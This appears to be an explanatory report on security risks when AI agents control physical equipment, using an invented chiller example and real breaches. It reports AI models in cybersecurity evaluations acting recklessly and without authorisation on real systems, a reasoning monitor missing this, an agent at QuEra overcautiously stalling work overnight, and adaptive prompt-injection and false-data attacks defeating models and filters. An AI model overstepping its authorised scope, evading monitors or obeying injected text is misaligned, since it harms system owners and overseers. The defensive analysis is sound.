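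Anthropic first described the events, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, which had received false information. In September, it withdrew much of that defence after finding that the models had interpreted evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. It also admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements.

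Anthropic reached this view partly by replaying the incidents with small changes. When it showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the model's run one piece at a time, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic also replayed the point where the model was about to commit to the malicious package. When the evidence that the target was real was stronger, the model said the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%. It went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without the stronger evidence.

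Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. In the replays, it took some action against the company 69% of the time. Adding a record that showed the business had existed for years barely changed the rate, which was 67%. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining actions only read data. A direct prohibition from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

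Even a clear instruction quickly lost much of its effect. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems it could touch, the model stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it had taken three steps since. The reminder came in the middle of a run that had already gone wrong. An instruction given at the start might stay effective for longer, but an agent that adjusts 200 buildings overnight would have to follow it for many more than three steps.

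Suppose the chiller manufacturer tests a new version of its agent on what its engineers believe is a simulated building, but the connector's address list points to a real one. The agent's instructions would wrongly describe the building as simulated, and the agent would repeat the mistake if asked where it was working. A credential valid only for the simulator would fail at the real building, whatever the agent or its engineers believed. The replays also suggest that the platform should state plainly that the agent has no permission, since Opus 4.7 responded much more to such a notice than to evidence that the target was real.

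A monitor that relies on an agent's reasoning can repeat the agent's errors. Anthropic tested one that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's false conclusion that everything was simulated.

Newer models take harmful actions less often, but still too often to be trusted to keep to their own limits. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the test can't show what they would do on a real network.

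These conditions were extreme. Anthropic had instructed the models to break into a computer and had switched off the cybersecurity safeguards that accompany its public products, and it considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. However, a model can also act without authorisation when the test set-up isn't faulty. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate case in August in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test that deliberately gave it internet access.

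## How would a compromised integration spread?

In the invented chiller example, a compromise could spread in four ways. An intruder could use the customer credentials that the manufacturer stores, add a harmful change to an update, mislead other agents that trust the chiller agent's output, or find credentials for other systems in stolen data. Attackers have used all of these methods except misleading other agents, which researchers have demonstrated only in experiments.

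| Route | In the chiller example | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|
| Stored credentials | An intruder at the manufacturer copies all 40 customers' credentials and sends commands without using the agent | Yes, at several companies |
| Poisoned update | An intruder alters the connector or the manual, and every building gets the change | Yes, with connectors and other software |
| Sideways, through trust | The platform's own agent believes a false report from the chiller agent and changes the ventilation | In experiments |
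| Onward, through secrets | A stolen work order contains the password to another system | Yes |

### Counting what an attacker could reach

An integration can be modelled as a graph, a set of points joined by arrows. Each point is something an attacker might control, such as a server, a credential or one operation in one building. An arrow from A to B means that whoever controls A can use B. Following the arrows from A gives its blast radius. For the chiller agent, it makes sense to count pairs of a building and an operation, such as "change the set-point in Building 12":

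*blast radius of A = number of building-operation pairs reachable from A*

| What the attacker steals | Calculation | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One credential shared by all customers | 200 × 6 | 1,200 |
| One customer's credential | 5 × 6 | 30 |
| A token for three operations in one building | 1 × 3 | 3 |
| The store of all 40 customers' credentials | 40 × 5 × 6 | 1,200 |

Separate credentials cut the damage by a factor of 40 if a thief gets one of them, but they make no difference if the thief gets the store that holds them all. Short-lived tokens have the same weakness, because a thief who can use all the stored approvals can request tokens for every building.

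The manufacturer can reduce the store's blast radius by keeping less in it. If the stored credentials only allowed reading telemetry, reading alarms, changing set-points and opening work orders, their theft would expose 200 × 4 = 800 pairs, none involving firmware. Alternatively, splitting the original store into four, with ten customers in each, would limit a single theft to 300 pairs if no one administrator's password opened all four.

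Reading an alarm has the same weight in this count as replacing a chiller's firmware, so an owner also needs to know which pairs an attacker could reach. The count also leaves out time, although access to three pairs for ten minutes is a smaller exposure than access to three pairs for a year.

### The Drift breach

In August 2025, an attacker used OAuth tokens stolen from Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent for company websites, to copy data from hundreds of organisations. Drift held the tokens because many companies had connected it to Salesforce, the platform where they kept customer records and support cases. As in the chiller example, one vendor's agent worked in another firm's platform, and the vendor held credentials for many customers.

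Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* reports findings by Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, that the intrusion had started months earlier. Between March and June 2025, the attacker had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing source code. They downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. They then entered Drift's systems on Amazon's cloud and took the customers' OAuth tokens.

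It is unclear how the attacker first got into the GitHub account. CyberScoop reported in September that Salesloft had not explained this or how the attacker moved from there to Amazon's cloud. According to Mandiant's final summary, the attacker used GitHub access tokens to look for secrets and copied some that were stored in software settings. One of those secrets may have given the attacker access to the cloud account, but the summary does not establish this.

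*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), written for Google's threat intelligence group, reports that the attacker exported large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts from 8 to 18 August. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Google assessed that the attacker mainly wanted more credentials. The attacker searched the stolen data for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service.

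Cloudflare (2025), an internet-infrastructure company that used Drift on its website, published the most detailed account from a victim. The attacker logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August and spent parts of the next two days learning how the data was organised and how many requests the system allowed. On 17 August, they copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. They deleted the export job to hide the theft, but Cloudflare reconstructed it from the remaining logs.

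On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access tokens and the refresh tokens that programs exchange for new ones. Salesforce also removed Drift from its app marketplace. Cloudflare did not learn that it was affected until 23 August, six days after the export.

Salesloft initially indicated that the breach affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. But on 28 August, Google reported that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. A graph that started from Drift's token store would have included the email accounts from the start.

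Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and brought it back on 16 September. It had already invalidated the OAuth tokens centrally, but customers who had connected other software with API keys had to revoke those keys themselves. If the chiller manufacturer used both, it could cut off the buildings with OAuth tokens in minutes but might have to wait for the other buildings' owners to revoke their API keys.

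The tokens worked for anyone with a copy, so the attacker sent requests straight to Salesforce without needing to deceive Drift's AI model. Better training for the model or a filter for prompt injection would not have stopped the attack.

Checking where requests came from might have helped. According to Clari/Salesloft, genuine Drift traffic should come only from a known set of internet addresses, and the attacker used others. Cloudflare now recommends restricting outside connections by address. But the attacker had also been inside Drift's cloud systems and might have been able to send the requests from there.

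### Gainsight and Klue

Two similar breaches followed. The first, in November 2025, involved Gainsight, whose customer-management software connects to Salesforce. FINRA, which regulates brokerage firms in the United States, says the unauthorised access took place between 23 October and 19 November. TechRepublic's *Salesforce Confirms New Breach Linked to Gainsight Apps* (2025) reported that Salesforce again revoked all the tokens and temporarily removed Gainsight's apps from its marketplace.

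The scale of the Gainsight breach is disputed. According to Particle.news' *Salesforce Revokes Gainsight Tokens as Breach Scope Disputed*, Google knew of more than 200 potentially affected Salesforce accounts, while Gainsight's chief executive said only a handful of customers had confirmed data theft. Both could be right, since Google's figure includes accounts that the attacker may have reached without a confirmed theft. Google's figure of 700 for Drift also counts potential victims.

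In June 2026, an attacker broke into Klue, which supplies companies with information about their competitors. Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026) explains that the attacker used a compromised GitHub token to add code to the service that connects Klue to other platforms. The added code collected customers' credentials. Encrypting the stored credentials would probably not have prevented this, because the service has to decrypt them before using them.

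FINRA's *Cybersecurity Alert* lists nine platforms for which the attacker stole tokens, including Salesforce, Slack, Zoom and Google Drive. A company that thought of Klue as a Salesforce add-on might therefore have had data outside Salesforce exposed too.

Accounts differ on how the attacker first got in. Datadog Security Labs' *Detecting the Klue supply chain attack in Salesforce instances* (2026), citing a report by one of the victims, traces the access to a credential that Klue had created for a prototype and never retired. The security firm CrowdStrike later identified the GitHub token but could not determine how the attacker had obtained it. The two accounts may describe different steps of the same intrusion. If the attacker did use the prototype credential, the chiller manufacturer should look for credentials left over from trials as well as those its agent uses today.

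Klue disabled the affected service on 12 June, the day after the attacker added the code and the same morning that Salesforce raised the alarm. This was too late for some customers, and extortion emails with a 48-hour deadline began to arrive on 16 June.

### The Airbyte breach

A 2026 breach at Airbyte combined stolen credentials with poisoned connectors. Airbyte's software copies data between companies' systems, and its cloud service stores the credentials for both ends. According to *What happened in our November cybersecurity incident* (Tricot, 2026), the attacker got in because one of Airbyte's MCP servers had insufficient security controls and a tool for building connectors could reach the company's internal network.

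| Pacific Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 November, 2:18–11:00 a.m. | The attacker probes both weaknesses and reaches the secrets in Airbyte's software-building system |
| 16 November, 6:20 p.m. | The attacker first gains access to customers' credentials |
| 16 November, 10:36 p.m. | Staff escalate the matter as a security incident |
| 17 November, 4:45 a.m. | Airbyte completes the shutdown of its cloud service |
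| 25 November, 7:02 a.m. | The attacker publishes the first tampered connector |
| 25 November, 1:40 p.m. | Airbyte finishes replacing the tampered software |

The full shutdown came more than ten hours after the attacker first accessed customers' credentials. For about 20% of cloud customers, Airbyte either confirmed that the attacker had read their credentials or could not rule it out. It found no evidence that the attacker took the data that customers were copying through its service. The same 20% share of the chiller manufacturer's 40 customers would be 8 customers, or 240 building-operation pairs.

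On 25 November, the attacker published altered versions of Airbyte's platform and nine of its connectors on Docker Hub, a public site for distributing software. For a few hours, these versions could send credentials to an outside server. They affected people who installed the open-source software and cloud customers whose jobs ran it. Customers whose credentials were safe on 16 November could still have lost them on 25 November.

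Tricot reports that the attacker gained the ability to publish on Docker Hub, but does not say when. If this happened during the first intrusion, the attacker still had that ability after the clean-up. Similarly, a manufacturer that replaced all 40 customer credentials after a breach would still be exposed if an intruder could publish its connector.

The attacker did not reach Airbyte Flex, a version of the product that handles data on the customer's own infrastructure, isolated from the cloud service. The chiller manufacturer could copy this design by keeping each customer's credential on a small computer in the customer's building, so that an intruder at the manufacturer would find no credentials to steal. The intruder could still send false instructions through the agent or put malicious code in the connector that the small computer installs, so the building would need its own limits.

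Airbyte believes the breach was part of a wave of attacks carried out with autonomous AI agents. It found signs of an open-source framework, most likely one called Artex, that runs known attack techniques at high speed. If attackers can automate the search for usable credentials, a manufacturer has less time to revoke them.

### Poisoned connectors and updates

An attacker can reach a company through a harmful connector that its staff install themselves. In September 2025, the security firm Koi reported that this had happened with postmark-mcp, an MCP server that let agents send email. Its developer had published it on npm, a public library of JavaScript software. Versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked normally, but version 1.0.16 contained one extra line that sent the developer a blind copy of every email. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, also lists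 1.0.16 as the first malicious version.

According to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*, the harmful version appeared on 17 September, and people downloaded the package more than 1,643 times before it was removed. The download count doesn't measure the number of victims, since one company may download a package many times and another may download it but never use it. The copied emails could include invoices and password-reset links.

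The postmark-mcp connector could add the extra copy of an email after the model had chosen the right tool and recipient, so it didn't have to mislead the model as a poisoned tool description does. A poisoned chiller connector could likewise receive a request for 8 °C, send 12 °C to the platform and report 8 °C back to the agent. Testing the model would not reveal this fault because it is in the connector, but an operator would find it by comparing the agent's requests with the platform's own log.

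If the manufacturer ran this connector centrally, one bad update would affect set-points and every other operation the connector handles in all 200 buildings. If each owner installed updates separately, owners who stayed on the old version would avoid the bad update but also miss security fixes.

Checking who published an update helps against some attacks. Plushcap's *Information Regarding Malicious "postmark-mcp" Package* records that the email company Postmark had nothing to do with the malicious package postmark-mcp. A customer who used only Postmark's official software would therefore have avoided it. The same check would not have protected Airbyte's users, because the attacker had gained the ability to publish as Airbyte.

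Both cases involved altered code. None of the breaches described here involved altered product knowledge, such as a false temperature limit in a manual. However, the manufacturer might distribute code and product knowledge through the same update system.

### When other agents trust the compromised one

A compromised agent can affect systems that its own credentials don't cover if other agents act on what it tells them. Suppose the building platform has a ventilation agent that reads the chiller agent's reports. An intruder who controls the chiller agent could report that every building is empty, and the ventilation agent might turn down the fans, which the chiller manufacturer never had permission to control. This would add one operation in each of 200 buildings, raising the blast radius from 1,200 pairs to 1,400.

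The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe a more complicated scenario, in which several agents plan work, look up information and carry out tasks for one another. The failure can begin without an attacker, when a small flaw makes the agents hand tasks back and forth until the system is overloaded. Some then produce false output, which others accept as true. One agent selects a malicious tool, which returns instructions that compromise a neighbouring agent and spread more false information.

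The scenario is hypothetical, but experiments support parts of it. The calendar attack by Nassi and colleagues spread from one agent to another inside Google's assistant. Some of the models that Zhu and colleagues tested often requested actions based on invalid approvals. Neither experiment shows a compromise spreading between agents run by different companies.

Sending a false report to another agent is less dependable for an attacker than using a stolen token. A token works on every request within its scope until it expires or someone revokes it, while a false report works only if the other agent accepts it and has the power to act. That may be why attackers in the known breaches relied on credentials and altered code. False reports will become more useful to attackers if companies let their agents take more instructions from one another.

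### Secrets in stolen data

Support records often contain credentials that nobody intended to store there. Cloudflare doesn't ask customers to put passwords or keys in support cases, but some paste them in while trying to fix a problem. When the company searched the data stolen through Drift, it found 104 of its own API tokens. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious activity connected with them.

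The Drift attacker tried at least one token of this kind. On 9 August, three days before entering Cloudflare's Salesforce account, they tested a token that Cloudflare had issued to a customer, but it was no longer valid. Cloudflare could not tell where the attacker got the token, but suggested another Drift victim as one possible source.

The Gainsight breach may have begun with secrets stolen in the Drift breach. TechRadar's *Salesforce says customer data may be exposed in Gainsight incident* reports that a member of the criminal group ShinyHunters said the group had used them to break in. The claim comes from the attackers, but it is plausible because Gainsight had confirmed losing data in the Drift breach, including the contents of support cases.

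There is better evidence for a chain of this kind at Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* traces the breach to an access key that the company had issued to Fireworks AI, which it used to train and run models. According to CyberSec24's *Malicious Claude Code Extension Hit Up to 5,000 Cursor Users* (2026), the key gave read-only access to old records of what Cursor's coding agents had done, and some of those records contained API credentials. The attackers reportedly used these credentials to enter more of Cursor's systems.

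The attackers, who had started with permission to read files at one supplier, used another stolen credential on 29 October 2026 to replace Anthropic's popular Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace with a malicious copy. The copy was available for about 11 hours and exposed up to 5,000 developers to an attempt to gain remote access to their computers, according to *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026). The records exposed in the intrusion belonged to fewer than 0.05% of Cursor's users.

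A chiller manufacturer might share its agent's records with its model supplier to find out why the agent made a mistake or to train a better one. Suppose a contractor had typed the password for Building 12's gateway into a work order, and the agent had read it. Someone who stole the records could then try to command that chiller without going through the platform. A graph of how a compromise could spread should therefore have an arrow from these harmless-looking records to the chiller, but the manufacturer can't know to add it until it has searched the records for secrets.

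### Whether any breach reached a machine

The attackers in the Drift, Gainsight, postmark-mcp, Klue, Airbyte and Cursor breaches took data and credentials, and in Cursor's case tried to get into developers' computers. None of these breaches involved a manufacturer's agent, and the published accounts report no effect on physical equipment. Researchers used the calendar attack to operate household devices, but only in a demonstration with Google's assistant.

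All of these cases began in business software, so they provide little evidence of how often attackers target equipment makers. Most of the stolen tokens gave access to sales records, email or files, so the attackers had no machines to control. The chiller manufacturer's tokens would work the same way but would also give access to set-points and, if the owners allowed it, firmware. At an assumed rate of one command per second, an intruder with the full credential store could change the set-point in all 200 buildings in 200 seconds, about as long as the export of Cloudflare's support cases took.

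## What changes when the command moves a machine?

When a command moves a machine, withdrawing the command doesn't necessarily reverse its effects. When the command arrives can matter as much as what it says to do, and two commands that are safe on their own can be dangerous together.

### Harm that nobody can reverse

In the invented chiller example, the agent can return a set-point to 7 °C within seconds, but that won't repair overheated servers or restore spoiled laboratory samples. A fault can also ruin the chiller itself, because water that stops flowing while the compressor keeps running can freeze and split the tubes.

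The name of a command doesn't always show whether its effect is permanent. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, on the blog elmerdata.ai, points out that a "read" command can use up material or expose a specimen if it starts a new measurement. Reading the chiller's telemetry has no such effect, because the sensors take measurements whether or not the agent asks for them. But testing a standby pump, which also returns only data, would start a motor that a technician might be working on.

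An emergency stop limits damage but doesn't reverse it. Agilent's *Emergency stops*, a help page for a robot that handles laboratory plates, warns that momentum may keep the arm moving after someone presses the button, and that operators may be unable to resume the run. A stationary robot is usually safe, but stopping a chiller cuts off its cooling to the building, so in a hospital it may be safer to keep the chiller running on fixed settings.

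### Machines that can't wait for an answer

A language model often takes seconds to respond, and many machines need a correction sooner. At QuEra, the quantum-computer maker that tested Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard (MHS), a control loop adjusts the laser within microseconds. According to QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026), the program that the agent wrote supervises this loop but is not part of it. Likewise, the chiller's own controller should run the compressor and respond to a loss of water flow, while the agent should only change the target temperature.

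Slow commands cause trouble too if a follow-up never arrives. Suppose the agent raises the set-point from 7 °C to 9 °C, intending to lower it two hours later, before staff come in, but then loses its connection. The chiller stays at 9 °C all morning. Sending each change with an end time would be safer, because the controller would then return to 7 °C without further instructions.

A command can also sit in a queue and take effect hours late. The ten-minute token described earlier prevents this only if the platform checks the token again when it carries out the command.

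### Two permitted changes and one overheated room

Suppose one building has a server room, and its owner lets the agent set the water from 6 °C to 8 °C and pause the chiller for up to four hours at night. The room settles at 22 °C with 7 °C water and at 23 °C with 8 °C water. Without cooling, it warms by 2 °C an hour, and the servers shut down at 31 °C. These numbers are invented.

| Set-point | Night pause | Highest room temperature |
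|---|---|---|
| 7 °C | None | 22 °C |
| 8 °C | None | 23 °C |
| 7 °C | Four hours | 30 °C |
| 8 °C | Four hours | 31 °C, and the servers shut down |

A platform that checks each command separately would accept both changes. They might come days apart, or from two of the manufacturer's agents that don't see each other's work. This can happen without anyone deceiving the agent. An attacker could also look for such a pair, and the manufacturer's agent has the product knowledge to find one.

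The platform could refuse any pause longer than three hours while the set-point is above 7 °C. It would also have to refuse to raise the set-point above 7 °C when such a pause is already scheduled, since the agent might schedule the pause first. This is manageable with two adjustable values, but ten values make 45 pairs to check, and some dangers may arise only from a combination of three changes.

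Putting a limit on the result is simpler. If cooling resumes whenever the server room reaches 27 °C, it doesn't matter which commands warmed the room. This takes one sensor and covers combinations of commands nobody thought of.

### Where a safety limit can sit

How much a limit protects depends heavily on where it is enforced. The table shows whether a limit still holds after an attacker takes control of the agent, the driver (or the connector, which does the same job in the chiller example), or the machine's controller.

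| Place | Example | Compromised agent | Compromised driver | Compromised controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's instructions | A sentence forbidding water above 9 °C | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Driver | Code that rejects any value above 9 °C | Holds, if the agent can't edit or bypass the driver | Fails | Fails |
| Controller | Firmware that enforces a wait between compressor starts | Holds, if the agent can't change the firmware | Holds, on the same condition | Fails |
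| Hard-wired interlock | A flow switch that cuts the compressor's power when water stops moving | Holds | Holds | Holds |

A limit in the agent's instructions still helps against honest mistakes. It fails in the second and third columns because a compromised driver or controller can ignore whatever the agent sends.

The strength of the driver limits in MHS is hard to judge. QuEra writes that MHS enforces limits, interlocks and emergency stops "at the hardware interface, independent of the model", which would protect against a misled agent. But QuEra's press release (2026) also says that agents operate within these limits "by default", which suggests that someone can change the default. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic MHS Lets AI Agents Control Machines, Raising Security Questions* (2026) notes that Anthropic's announcement gives no details on authentication or on how to verify that a driver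 is intact. An interlock that exists only in the driver's code belongs in the second row of the table.

Universal Robots' *Testing Agentic Physical AI on UR Cobots* describes a sounder arrangement, in which an agent coordinated four of the company's robotic arms through MHS while the robots' existing safety system stayed in control. The arms are made to work alongside people. The MHS limits were an extra layer that could stop the agent earlier, and if the driver failed, the existing safety system would still be in place.

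Controllers need their own protection because attackers can target them directly. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents with network access to real industrial controllers caused lasting harm to a simulated physical process in 75 of 240 attempts (31.3%).

A hard-wired interlock avoids this problem because it contains no software to alter. On the Agilent robot, pressing the red button interrupts a safety circuit, which disables the motors (Agilent). Some plants instead use a separate safety computer, which is a weaker barrier if an attacker can reach it over a network. The Triton malware, discovered in 2017 at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, targeted such computers.

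An interlock responds only to the condition it senses. The flow switch protects the chiller's tubes but not the server room, which would need its own thermostat wired to a backup cooling unit. Installing interlocks in 200 buildings also costs money, so owners will probably use them only to prevent the worst outcomes and rely on software to keep occupants comfortable.

### Six faults at Carnegie Mellon

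The only published safety test of MHS comes from Carnegie Mellon University, where an agent ran a liquid handler, a plate reader, a robotic arm and several cameras. Before the main experiment, the researchers created six faults: a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy reader, a disconnected camera, an unreachable device and an active emergency stop. The system blocked all six before any device moved, according to noze. A check that caught the rotated plate only after the arm had started moving might have come too late.

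Six trials are too few to show that the system blocks faults reliably. A system that missed one fault in ten would still have a 53% chance of blocking six in a row, and one that missed 39% would have about a 5% chance. At the usual 95% confidence level, the test therefore rules out only miss rates above 39%. Ruling out a miss rate above 1% would take about 300 trials without a miss. The 39% figure also assumes that the six faults were a random sample of everything that might go wrong. The researchers chose them, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests.

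One of the six may be weak evidence about the software, because the emergency stop may have cut power to the motors, as Agilent's does. In that case, nothing could have moved even if the software had ignored the stop.

They were also faults, not attacks: no one in the test forged a reading, stole a credential or altered a driver. A camera can detect a missing plate, but an attacker could feed the system an old picture that shows the plate in place. elmerdata.ai suggests testing conflicting commands, out-of-date readings and revoked access, and reporting the number of trials for each.

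noze credits the drivers with stopping the devices, but the software the team wrote to coordinate the equipment may have done it. Noticing that a plate is missing may require comparing a camera's view with what the arm is about to do. If the coordinating software made that check, an agent that could send commands straight to a driver could bypass the check.

After the fault tests, the agent made a decision that no equipment limit covers. It measured a series of dilutions and rejected the results because the readings had saturated at high concentrations. It then discarded the plate and repeated the work on a fresh one, lowering the top concentration from 200 to 100 micrograms per millilitre. No one approved this at the time, although the researchers had designed the workflow to allow it and, according to elmerdata.ai, an expert would probably have done the same.

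The liquid was a dye standing in for a drug, so little was lost when the plate was discarded. If the plate had held the last sample from a patient, the same movements would have destroyed it, even with every device operating within its limits. The laboratory would need a separate rule about which materials the agent may use up.

### Idle nights at QuEra, more bubbles at Genentech

QuEra gave its agent control of about $700,000 of laser equipment on a test bench. The agent often stopped to ask for confirmation before actions it considered even slightly risky, and some experiments sat idle all night because nobody was there to answer. The team accepted this, noze reports, because "an overly cautious agent is preferable to one that is not cautious enough". QuEra's two posts on its website don't mention the pauses. In its press release, QuEra says that engineers "reviewed every step". This is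 unlikely to mean that they approved each step in advance, since the agent worked through the night.

Waiting for permission was safe at QuEra because an idle test bench harms nobody. But if the chiller agent waited until morning for permission to restart a chiller, the building would warm up. The owner therefore has to decide in advance what the machine does while the agent waits. The pauses are also weak protection against an attacker, because the agent itself decided which actions were risky. An agent that accepted a false diagnosis might not pause.

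QuEra's agent could learn by trial and error because its mistakes were reversible. It evaluated about 12,500 settings while tuning a laser. Whenever a setting made the laser lose its frequency lock, the system detected the loss and restored the previous setting. No setting threw the laser into a wrong frequency mode, which is harder to recover from. A person still had to supervise the overall direction. QuEra says its laser specialist, Evgeny Ostroumov, stopped the agent more than once from pursuing ideas that looked right but weren't.

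At the biotechnology company Genentech, an agent measuring protein in samples made a physical fault worse. Bubbles in a thick solution caused an error, and the agent tried again in the same well (a small hollow in the plate) with different settings, which stirred the liquid and produced more bubbles. The researchers told it to move to a clean well and mix less, and it did so for the rest of the run.

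Retrying is good practice in software, where a failed request often has no lasting effect, but every attempt to run a machine has a physical effect. If a chiller shut down because its motor had overheated, each attempt to restart it would heat the motor further. A limit on pipetting speed probably wouldn't have helped at Genentech, because nothing suggests that the retries were outside the permitted range. A limit on the number of attempts would have helped, and the driver or the controller could enforce it regardless of what the agent believed had caused the failure.

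### The December 2025 principles

Government agencies had advised more caution before these pilots began. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary guidance for operators of critical infrastructure from nine agencies in seven countries, including CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Its definition of operational technology includes building-management systems, so the advice would suit a hospital's chillers.

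The agencies prefer designs in which the control network pushes data out to the AI system, so that the AI system needs no permanent connection into the network. Three of the chiller agent's six operations fit this design easily. The building can send out its telemetry and alarms, and work orders can go to a separate maintenance system. The other three, changing set-points, changing schedules and updating firmware, require sending data into the control network.

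The agent could leave a proposed set-point on an outside server, and a program in the building would collect it every 15 minutes, check it against local limits and apply it if it passed. An intruder in the manufacturer's systems would then have no open connection into the building, although a bad set-point within the limits would still be applied.

The agencies also advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI is changing the control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds or readings from a different sensor to decide when a person steps in. They don't ask for a person to approve every command. For the chiller, a person could set the permitted range once and take over when the server room gets too warm, which avoids the 800 approvals a day calculated earlier.

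The agencies are firmer about safety decisions, writing that language models "almost certainly should not" make them in these environments. The chiller agent could therefore choose between 7 °C and 8 °C to save energy, but not decide whether it is safe to ignore a low-flow alarm.

If the AI fails, equipment should return to conventional automation or manual control. The agencies want operators to set thresholds for this in advance and to include ways of bypassing the AI in their emergency plans. The chiller's controller, for example, could go back to 7 °C and the ordinary schedule if it received nothing from the agent for an hour. This timeout would not catch a compromised agent, which would keep sending plausible commands, so the controller also needs a trigger based on the building itself, such as the server room's temperature.

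Manual control requires people who still know how to run the equipment. The agencies warn that staff may lose these skills if they rely heavily on AI.

### The case for direct control

Direct control appeals to many companies because it needs fewer experts on site. When one of QuEra's lasers lost its frequency, a specialist sometimes had to drive to the laboratory at night and spend 5 to 10 minutes restoring it. The program the agent wrote usually does this within seconds. Customers who install quantum computers on their own premises may have no laser specialist. The agencies worry about the loss of such skills, but reducing the need for them is close to the purpose of QuEra's product.

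Automata (2026), which sells laboratory automation, attributes about 80% of its robotic-arm errors to misplaced labware such as plates. A person used to have to correct each error, but the company says its software can now do this while the operator is in a meeting. Universal Robots argues that the difficulty of connecting machines from different makers has held back automation for decades, and expects agents to take over much of that work. An agent discovered four of its robots on the network and worked out how to pass objects between them, though no program had linked them in advance.

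Interest in direct control extends beyond Anthropic's partners. OpenAI says researchers in MIT's EQuS group let an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol run measurements from start to finish on live equipment. The agent measured superconducting qubits, the basic units of one type of quantum computer.

These companies sell the products they praise, and their figures are sometimes imprecise. QuEra says its four specialists spent two to three weeks on their earlier recovery script, but elmerdata.ai noticed that the account published with Anthropic's announcement says several months. The companies' underlying argument is still reasonable, and elmerdata.ai explains it well. An agent should be compared with the way people do the work now, including their delays and errors, rather than with a flawless person. Delays also cause harm, for example when a faulty chiller goes unrepaired until a technician arrives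 on Monday.

The two sides conflict less than they first appear to. QuEra's recovery program runs without an AI model, so it would fit the agencies' principles much better than an agent that makes each decision live. However, QuEra's separate tuning process still relies on an agent making live decisions.

A person can also keep the final decision while an agent does the tedious monitoring. The University of Washington's agent watches a DNA-copying reaction and, before halting it, asks the researcher whether to stop or continue, according to elmerdata.ai.

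The chiller manufacturer could follow QuEra's example by letting its agent develop a control program on a test chiller, where mistakes harm nobody, and installing the program only after engineers had reviewed it. But a test chiller can't reproduce all the differences between buildings. A program that worked in testing might not allow for a server room added last year, so each building would need its own trial and limits.

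## Which safeguards work when the agent has been deceived?

A check outside the model can stop a deceived agent's command if a fixed rule forbids it. It usually can't stop a command that the rules allow and that does harm only because the agent's reason for it is false. In the invented chiller example, suppose the false work-order note leads the agent to raise Building 12's water temperature on a hot morning, when the building is full. The permitted range is 6 °C to 9 °C, so the check would block a command for 15 °C but not one for 9 °C.

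### How far the model can protect itself

Developers can train a model to ignore planted instructions, or filter its input for them. Both rely on a model to recognise hostile text, and both work much better against fixed attacks than against an attacker who keeps trying.

*BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks. The original injections succeeded on at most 4% of tasks. When the attacker could revise the wording over up to 64 attempts, the success rate rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and at least 79% against the other five. Attacks that tried to change something, as a set-point command does, were harder but still succeeded 8% of the time against Sonnet 5 and 29% against GPT-5.5.

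Newer models also fail if the attacker keeps trying. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most resistant model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, withstood 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times, but only 66% at the attacker's full budget.

An attacker who leaves notes in work orders may never learn whether the notes worked, so this kind of search is slower against a chiller. But an attacker who is also a customer of the manufacturer could practise on their own building and then use the best wording on someone else's.

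Filters have the same weakness. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite injections over six rounds, using only feedback on which ones had succeeded. A filter called PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on an agent using GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the rewritten attacks succeeded. PIGuard also removed harmless text that the agent needed, so the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 66.7% to 43.9%. With another filter, DataFilter, 33.4% of the rewritten attacks succeeded, although *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) had reported a success rate below 1% for adaptive attacks designed by people.

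False data is harder to filter than injected instructions. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested text that imitates the format of trusted records. For example, a model might mistake a line in the body of an email for the sender's name. An agent using GPT-5.2 obeyed ordinary injected instructions in 0.2% of cases but acted on false data in 49.1%. A filter trained to spot injected instructions detected none of the 108 false-data attacks. A second model, which checked whether the agent was still doing the user's task, let 94 of them through, which is unsurprising because the agent was still doing that task, but with the wrong facts.

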